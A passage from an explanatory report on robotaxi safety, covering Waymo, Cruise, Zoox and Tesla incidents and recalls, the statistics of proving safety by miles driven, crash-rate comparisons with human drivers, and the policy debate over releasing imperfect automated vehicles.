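Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

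Waymo's software recognised the officer and obeyed his instruction to wait, but apparently didn't retain it once a truck passed in front of him and the sensors could no longer detect him. Any competent driver would have kept waiting, because the instruction still applies when the officer is out of sight, much as a red light still applies when a bus hides it.

Engineers can make the software remember an instruction, but then they have to decide for how long. If the officer walks off while the truck is in the way, a car that waits for his next signal may wait forever. Human drivers use other clues, such as whether the cars beside them have started moving. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

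The worst known failure of this kind involved a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of the taxi, which was in the next lane. The taxi braked but hit her too, which few drivers could have avoided, and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, its standard response to a minor crash. The woman was trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

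A driver who has just hit someone and can no longer see her should assume she may be under the car. Cruise's sensors had detected the woman before the first collision, but the software didn't connect her with the impact that followed. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so they would stay still after a similar crash. Cruise made its position much worse by failing to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. It later admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

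Zoox had a similar but milder incident in May 2025. One of its shuttles braked while turning in San Francisco, and a person on an electric scooter ran into it and fell beside it. The shuttle then started moving again and completed its turn without touching the rider. Zoox issued a recall so that its vehicles would stay stopped when someone might be lying close by. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually considerate, but in both cases moving was dangerous because a person was on the ground.

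### Many cars at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. California drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign in every direction. Waymo's software did the same, but it sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that the signal was out. According to SFist, the requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and cars stood in traffic waiting for replies.

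Suppose 500 cars reach dark traffic lights within the same minute, and a worker needs 30 seconds to help each one. A team of 70, the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026, would take more than three and a half minutes to help them all. By then the first cars would be waiting at the next dark light, and every stopped car would be delaying the traffic behind it.

Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so most of the software's decisions were fine. The company had kept the confirmation step from an earlier, more cautious stage, and promised to give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. That would reduce one risk but increase another, because a car that asks for confirmation less often will also make more of its mistakes without help.

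Shared software is another reason that many cars can fail together. In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and the software predicted the pickup's path wrongly both times. Seven Waymos drove between the same kind of cones in the Bay Area on a single day in May 2026. A closure that misleads one Waymo may well mislead every Waymo that arrives until somebody steps in, whereas one human driver's confusion is little evidence that the next driver will be confused. Shared software also lets Waymo correct all its cars with one update.

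### A child in Santa Monica

A Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, but it is less clear that the software failed in this case. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles per hour to under six before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. The child had minor injuries. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

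If the model is right, that is a strong defence of the braking, but it doesn't address whether the car approached too fast. Braking equally hard over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 miles per hour to six takes off 17² − 6², or 253, which is enough to stop a car from just under 16. A car doing 15 would therefore have stopped before reaching the child if it had begun braking at the same place.

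Two miles per hour is a small difference, and a slower car would have reached that place slightly later, so the encounter would not have been identical. But a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time, with a double-parked SUV blocking the view, might reasonably have slowed to 15 mph or even 10. Many ordinary drivers would have been going faster than 17. Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, and NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for the time and place. Waymo has compared its car with how an attentive driver would have reacted after the child appeared, but it is more useful to compare the car's speed with the speed such a driver would have chosen beforehand.

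### Tesla's thinner record

Tesla's driverless service is newer and much smaller, and the public knows less about its failures. In June 2025, in the first days of its Austin service, a passenger filmed a Tesla as it began a left turn from the turn lane, changed course and drove a short distance on the wrong side of the road. A Tesla employee was in the passenger seat. The oncoming lane happened to be empty. A competent driver would have completed the turn or stayed in the correct lane.

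NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. AutoGuide later reported that the agency's records contained eight Cybercab crashes, one at high speed. These may include crashes in which someone else hit the Cybercab, and the count doesn't show what the software detected or why it acted as it did. In 2025 Tesla had NHTSA withhold the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders couldn't sort those crashes as they can Waymo's. Waymo's list of named failures is long partly because it drives and discloses much more than Tesla.

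### How rare were these situations?

A few of these situations were rare. Hardly anyone will ever have another car throw a pedestrian in front of them, as happened to the Cruise taxi. Most drivers go years without a power cut that darkens half a city, and someone from outside California might never encounter a traffic break.

School buses are ordinary in the United States, where hundreds of thousands run every school day and morning commuters expect to stop for them. Roadworks, people crossing away from crosswalks and police officers waving traffic through an intersection are ordinary too. Flooded roads are seasonal in Texas, but they are familiar enough that learner drivers are taught about them.

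The long tail therefore can't be the whole explanation. Koopman's argument was about hazards a company hasn't yet encountered, but Waymo's engineers knew about school buses and had written special features for them. One of those features caused the trouble when an update changed another part of the software. This suggests that ordinary situations can stay difficult because several requirements apply at once, and engineers can't easily predict how changing one will affect the others.

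Ordinary situations also give a car many chances to fail. Suppose 200 Waymos in Austin each met a stopped school bus every second school day. They would have 6,500 encounters over 65 school days, and the district's 19 violations would be a failure rate of about 0.3%. A careful driver should do better than that, but some people evidently don't drive carefully, including the five who passed the bus on 12 January. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the report gives no rate for people or for the cars.

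## How many miles prove safety, and what do the crash records show?

A list of failures shows what goes wrong but not how often a fleet hurts people, and measuring that takes many miles of driving. A million miles without a death is almost no evidence that a fleet is safe, because ordinary drivers would cover the same distance without one about 99% of the time. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fleet would have to drive before its record became meaningful evidence of its safety.

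### Three questions about deaths

They first asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that its death rate is no worse than the human one, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through that mile without one, and Rⁿ is the chance of getting through n miles. A fleet that is only as safe as people should rarely pass the test by luck. At a confidence level C, its chance of passing should be 1 − C, which gives

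n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death, or about three times the average distance between deaths for human drivers. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total, and if two occur, it needs about 580 million.

Passing only shows that the death rate is below a limit. To measure the rate to within 20%, a fleet has to drive until there have been about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error on a count of x is roughly 1.96/√x. If the fleet is as safe as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

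The third question was how far a fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers must drive to show that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock allowed a 5% chance of wrongly declaring an ordinary fleet better, and wanted an 80% chance of recognising the better fleet, which statisticians call 80% power. They calculated that this would take 11 billion miles. At 5 billion, a fleet that was 20% safer would fail the test half the time.

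Injuries and crashes are much more common, so they take fewer miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for all three.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
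| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 2016 these distances seemed impractical. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars, more than any company was known to have, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Those cars would have needed 12.5 years for the first answer about deaths and about 500 years for the third, which requires 11 billion miles. Waymo's fleet now drives as far in under six weeks as those 100 cars would in a year, but at that pace it would still need more than fifty years to drive 11 billion miles.

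Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo instead relied on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system was safe enough to release. Most of the crash data came after release.

### Large improvements are easier to show

The 11 billion miles figure depends heavily on the 20% improvement. The distance needed is proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the true improvement as a fraction. Demonstrating a 5% improvement instead of 20% takes 19 times as many miles, or 215 billion.

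Chance can easily hide a small difference in crash rates. Over a distance in which people would average ten crashes, a fleet that crashes 20% less often would average eight, and either group could have eight or ten. A fleet that crashes 95% less often would average half a crash, and ordinary drivers would almost never do that well.

Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable for a very safe fleet because it uses an approximation that needs about 30 expected deaths. By an exact calculation, a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile than ordinary drivers would need about 580 million miles to show that it is safer. Over that distance, ordinary drivers would average 6.3 deaths and have two or fewer only 5% of the time, while the safer fleet would average 1.3 and have two or fewer 87% of the time. A fleet with only 20% fewer deaths per mile would need about twenty times the distance.

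### A fleet that keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the fleet's risk stays the same while the miles add up. Human driving changes slowly, but a company can change overnight how thousands of cars drive. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, describes each software release as an abrupt change in the risk that an insurer has to price. Miles driven with last year's software are therefore weaker evidence of how safe this year's software is.

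Suppose a new software release triples Waymo's rate of injury crashes, and the company takes two weeks to notice. In that time the fleet drives 8 million miles and has about 16 injury crashes instead of five. The two-week count would alarm anyone watching it, but the figure for all of Waymo's driving to date would only drop from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 81% fewer.

Waymo replies that splitting the data by release would leave too few crashes per release to analyse, and that researchers routinely pool data on different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so much. These are fair points about the technology's average effect, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether last month's release is safe.

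Outsiders can roughly estimate Waymo's recent performance by subtracting one set of published cumulative results from the next. Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected by the end of March and 841 fewer by the end of June. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had roughly 30 injury crashes in those three months, when human drivers would have had about 160. That is a reduction of a little over 80%, so Waymo's safety doesn't seem to have declined recently. The subtraction isn't exact because Waymo sometimes revises its methods.

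### Waymo's count to June 2026

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order on crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Some of the totals below are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

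| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

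Three is a small number, so chance could have made it quite different. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, it would have had three or fewer 2.5% of the time. If the true average were 0.62, it would have had three or more 2.5% of the time. Dividing each figure by 58 and subtracting the result from one gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction.

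The interval accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's own count and is calculated as if the 58 were exact. Waymo needs a police report to confirm that an injury was serious, and it marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If three such cases later turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop to 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. The conclusion would still hold, but the reduction isn't known to the nearest percentage point.

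The injury figure depends much less on chance. With 183 crashes, the interval is about 79% to 85%, so any serious doubt about it has to concern the human figure used for comparison.

### Where the human number comes from

Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, rather than the national crash rates given earlier. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because its cars had done little driving on them.

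It then weights the result by where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.8 instead, the average people would have if they drove in the same places. If the fleet has two injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 58% lower than that weighted average, but only 29% lower than the unweighted one.

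The next step adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. The estimate is national, and drivers in San Francisco may report more or less often than drivers elsewhere. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo applies no correction to serious injuries or airbag crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too.

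The human crash rate counts the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's rate counts each Waymo in a crash, so a comparable human rate has to count every car in a crash. Critics who divide the national number of crashes by the national mileage make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

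At this stage, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing hit its car, because police records don't list a vehicle that nobody touched. That treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it could hide crashes that self-driving cars cause by stopping in odd places. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. It wasn't qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. After two minutes, an SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but a comparison that covers only surface streets and vehicles in contact would exclude it on both grounds.

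### The company's studies and the insurers' claims

Waymo's method comes from papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The second, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), extended this to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. The biggest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, which also stand out in the 2026 data. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed about the same size while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, although an error in the method would persist too.

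Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to count claims by third parties, meaning people not covered by the vehicle's policy who say it harmed them or their property. Its first peer-reviewed study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to Jang, Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims over that distance, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas.

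Two injury claims against about 25 expected is again a small count, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The insurance studies aren't fully independent, because three of the six people who wrote the first one also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers.

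### An outside count

The best independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. To address the reporting problem, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the car. They did this instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

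The researchers judged that only 22% of the crashes would have qualified, even counting the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The study is a preprint, so journal reviewers may still ask for changes.

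Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that result is based on two crashes, so the true rate there could have been several times higher or lower.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported injuries. The IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is only 1.27. Without the correction, the two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. They probably differ in San Francisco because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use most.

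Waymo's approach is probably closer to the truth, but a deliberately harsher comparison also favors its cars. This comparison applies the unweighted, uncorrected IIHS rates for human injury crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin to Waymo's miles in those four places. At those rates, human drivers would have had about 373 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 176, or 53% fewer, even though the comparison counts injuries that people allege against Waymo and ignores unreported human crashes. Correcting only for those unreported crashes brings the reduction back to 68%. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the result by tens of percentage points, far more than chance can, but no reasonable choice makes Waymo's cars worse than human drivers.

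The IIHS method also has a weakness, because the companies write the crash descriptions and sometimes leave out details. The researchers had to judge whether each crash was reportable, and when in doubt they counted it against the self-driving car. They checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of the others.

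### What kind of crashes remain

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. This comparison can't show whether self-driving cars crash less often, but it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. A language model sorted the descriptions of crashes reported to NHTSA into the categories used for a national sample of police reports.

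The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in our unprotected left turn, was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also much less common. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle ahead, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

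The turning result is the less certain of the two findings about crash types. Jang couldn't directly check how accurately the model had identified such crashes, and one of the rougher checks could not rule out that driverless cars had as large a share of them as people did. The study also shows why company descriptions should be read with care. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification, based on the companies' text, matched in only seven. The IIHS researchers read the same sort of text, but they mainly asked how bad the crash was, which depends less on who hit whom.

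A journalist at Understanding AI found a similar pattern after reading Waymo's reports of 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was usually too cautious, for example by stopping where nobody expected it to.

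This makes the low overall numbers easier to believe, because a car that watches in every direction and doesn't speed should rarely hit anything at an intersection but has much less control over the driver behind it.

### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, while a private car always has at least one person in it. An empty car will have fewer injury crashes than an occupied one that drives the same way, because it has no occupants to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and those were much less likely to injure anyone.

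Jang tried to measure the effect in the more serious crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. If having someone in every car raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, its 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. This estimate is rough, partly because taxis carrying passengers take different routes and drive at different times than taxis heading to their next pick-up.

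Waymo's best reply is that crashes that set off airbags are also down by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. One can also reasonably argue that keeping people out of crashes is a real benefit.

The safety benefit is smaller if robotaxis drive many extra miles without passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California last summer had no passenger. Counting all its injury crashes but only its miles with a passenger would lower the 82% reduction to about 66%. The lower figure is more relevant for a city deciding whether to replace private car trips with robotaxi trips, but less so when the alternative is an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty.

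### Deaths

The records provide much less evidence about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo from 2021 to 2024. In the same places, human-driven vehicles had 4,895 fatal crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 involvements in Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

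People have since died in crashes involving Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the rider, who died. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). From these accounts, other drivers seem to have been mainly responsible. But the human rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to count all of these crashes.

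Suppose the first two were the only fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles to June. At the human rate from the IIHS study, there would have been about six. Ordinary drivers would have two or fewer over that distance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Six is probably also too high an estimate, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and slower crashes kill fewer people. If the right number is four, ordinary drivers would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

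Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its deaths with those of human drivers, and includes them with serious injuries. That combined figure is the best reason to expect fewer deaths, since whatever prevents serious crashes should usually prevent fatal ones. Waymo also recreated fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this test leaves out any new kind of fatal crash that a self-driving car might cause. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but the count of deaths doesn't yet prove it.

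### Three common objections

Critics often point out that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, as Quartz noted in its report on the spring figures. Waymo publishes the files behind its results, so others can repeat the calculations, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar answer by a different method. But the researchers had to accept Waymo's mileage without verifying it. Overstating the miles by 10% would have had a small effect, raising Waymo's apparent reduction in injury crashes from about 80% to 82%.

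The lack of freeway data is a better objection. Excluding freeways from both the Waymo and human data keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to surface streets, so it doesn't measure how dangerous it was for Waymo's cars to enter closed freeway lanes in 2026. Waymo says it will publish freeway results separately once it has enough miles, which will take longer now that it has suspended freeway rides.

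The third objection is that the average driver is a poor standard because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low". Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that people actually do, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Without that mileage, their crash rate can't be calculated for comparison. Whether the average driver is the right standard is a separate question from whether Waymo has beaten it.

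Some unfavourable numbers in these studies don't reflect real weaknesses. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs reports that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Jacobs found this unexpected because Waymo's sensors don't need light. But the taxis may do more of their driving at night. Mileage by time of day isn't available for either group, so we can't tell from these percentages which is riskier in the dark.

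### Tesla's figures

Tesla has published crash figures for its driver assistance for years, and they look even better than Waymo's. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot. Teslas driven without it had one every 993,000 miles, and Tesla put the national average at one every 702,000 miles.

These figures describe a person and a computer driving together, so they can't show what would happen if the computer drove alone. Tesla also counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed.

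The larger problem is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are less common anyway. Suppose Teslas crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million miles in town, whether Autopilot is on or off. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 40% of other miles are on highways, the overall rates are 0.65 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 1.4 without it. Autopilot would appear to cut crashes by more than half, even though it makes no difference on either kind of road. Waymo's weighting by place is meant to remove this sort of error, but Tesla's headline comparison has no similar adjustment. Tesla's comparison also uses a national average that includes older cars with less safety equipment.

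Tesla has released total mileage for its robotaxis but, unlike Waymo, no comparison with human drivers. The robotaxis drove 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin, so four or fewer for Tesla would be decent evidence that its cars were safer. Human drivers would average only half a serious-injury crash, so a Tesla record with no serious injuries would show very little.

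Even the mileage is uncertain, because Tesla's December total of 10 million "autonomous" miles may include supervised driving. Dividing the same number of crashes by the larger total would make the crash rate look less than a third as high.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage in a form researchers could use. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place, and whether a person was supervising. They also warn that reading crash descriptions one by one won't work for much longer, because the fleets are growing too fast.

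## Is a lower crash rate the same as good driving?

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. But Waymo says it doesn't use the comparison with human drivers to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and that it decides that separately before each release. Some of its supporters go further. They think injuring far fewer people per mile than human drivers do matters more than anything else about a fleet's driving. NetChoice, an advocacy group, puts it this way: "We Should Advance Safety, Not Seek Perfection".

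### The cost of waiting

The best-known version of this argument is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. The report compares letting the public use automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths year by year, with and without automated cars. Its user has to supply assumptions, including how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older automated cars can be upgraded. The model predicts none of these, so the researchers ran it for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

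| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the long run, early release saved more lives under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves tried. But very little of the saving comes from the first cars. At the 2024 death toll, cars that are 10% safer and drive 10% of all miles would save about 390 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles would save about 28,000. The argument for early release therefore depends on it bringing that later stage forward, which it does if cars improve mainly through widespread use. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that cars would improve quickly without such use.

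Waymo's history is some evidence against that assumption. Its first peer-reviewed crash study found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, about as far as 500 average Americans drive in a year. So Waymo came close to RAND's stricter standard with a tiny fleet, though only on selected streets, and the study measured injuries, not deaths. A car that anyone could buy and use anywhere would probably take much longer to meet that standard. For taxis, at least, meeting a strict standard seems to have taken less time than RAND's scenarios assume.

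Few lives depend directly on Waymo's fleet today. Its cars, about 4,000 of them, each drive 69,000 miles a year, for a total of 276 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. Injuries are a better argument against pausing the service, because there could be about 70 more injury crashes a month if people drove those miles instead.

Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt". According to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), "just better than average" may be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and a middle ground may save the most lives. The backlash after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian helped to end the company, but Waymo kept growing. RAND disclosed that Kalra's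 husband had co-founded Nuro, a robotics company developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's self-driving car project. It said neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

### Who carries the risk

Kalra and Groves were answering people who want nearly perfect cars. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who warned about the long tail, doesn't demand near-perfection, but he objects that a total can hide too much. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed.

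Suppose that crashes in a city kill 80 people in vehicles and 20 on foot each year, and that after self-driving cars arrive the figures are 10 and 40. Fifty fewer people die each year, but someone who walks everywhere is now twice as likely to be killed, perhaps by a taxi they can't afford to ride in.

One good reply is that people who didn't know whether they would be walking or riding should still prefer the new arrangement, because their overall risk has halved. This argument works well if the same people walk and ride, but less well for children and for anyone who rarely travels by car. A city can also look for a third option, such as keeping the cars but requiring the company to slow them down around pedestrians.

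An even better reply is that Waymo's own figures show injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each down by more than 80%, so it hasn't made its passengers safer at the expense of those groups. The effect on other groups is harder to check. Koopman and Widen mention roadside emergency workers, whom the published totals don't count separately. They also point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The area is also one of the city's busiest for emergency calls, so fire crews would encounter more robotaxis there even if the cars behaved the same way everywhere.

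Koopman and Widen add that robotaxis could make travel more dangerous by drawing people away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That figure is too low if robotaxis replace car trips, which would have to grow more than fivefold because Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. It is too high if they replace train trips, since even the first mile adds some risk.

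### Negligence and lawbreaking

Courts judge what a driver did on one occasion. A woman who rolls through a stop sign and hits a pedestrian can't defend herself by listing the crashes she has avoided elsewhere.

Engineers once programmed a driver-assistance system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a recall. Koopman and Widen imagine a study finding that this made the roads safer overall because fewer cars were hit from behind. They think people would still call the rolling stops an unreasonable risk, since the company would have automated a violation of traffic law. If one of its cars then hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected, the company could also be liable for negligent driving.

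If rolling stops really are safer, a defender could fairly say that legislators should change the law, but that doesn't entitle a company to change it by itself. A stronger reply is that negligence law mostly decides who pays after a crash. A company can compensate everyone its cars wrongly injure and still run a fleet that spares far more people than it hurts. One case of negligent driving therefore doesn't show that the city would be better off without the fleet.

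In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver in each situation. Applied strictly, this test could ban a fleet that was far better than people in 99 situations and slightly worse in one. No human driver is careful and competent all the time either. But Koopman is mainly concerned with clear-cut situations that a reasonable driver would have under control. If a company's cars can't handle one of these, he wants the company to remove it from the operating domain until they can, while continuing to operate everywhere else.

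His test still depends on what counts as one situation. If "stopped school bus" is a situation, perhaps "stopped school bus at dusk, half hidden by a truck" is too. With narrow enough categories, any fleet will probably do worse than a careful person in at least one of them.

### Harm without a crash

Crash statistics leave out some harms. San Francisco's emergency services reported 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. In some cases, a car stopped when it couldn't determine how to proceed. Stopping made the car less likely to hit anything, but it could also delay a fire engine on its way to an emergency several streets away. Other cars drove through emergency tape and dragged it down the street along with fallen power lines.

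Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt a person. Human drivers get in the way of fire engines too, and the 841 injury crashes Waymo avoided would presumably have required hundreds of ambulance trips. Emergency services may well be better off overall, even though some crews get stuck behind stationary taxis.

Koopman and Widen would deal with this by setting fixed limits on what the car may do. For example, it should leave the traffic lane whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the software calculates no risk of a collision. It might also avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck. These are rules for individual decisions, so they raise the problem of exceptions again. For instance, the car should stay in the lane if the only space outside it is a pavement full of people.

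### Which human?

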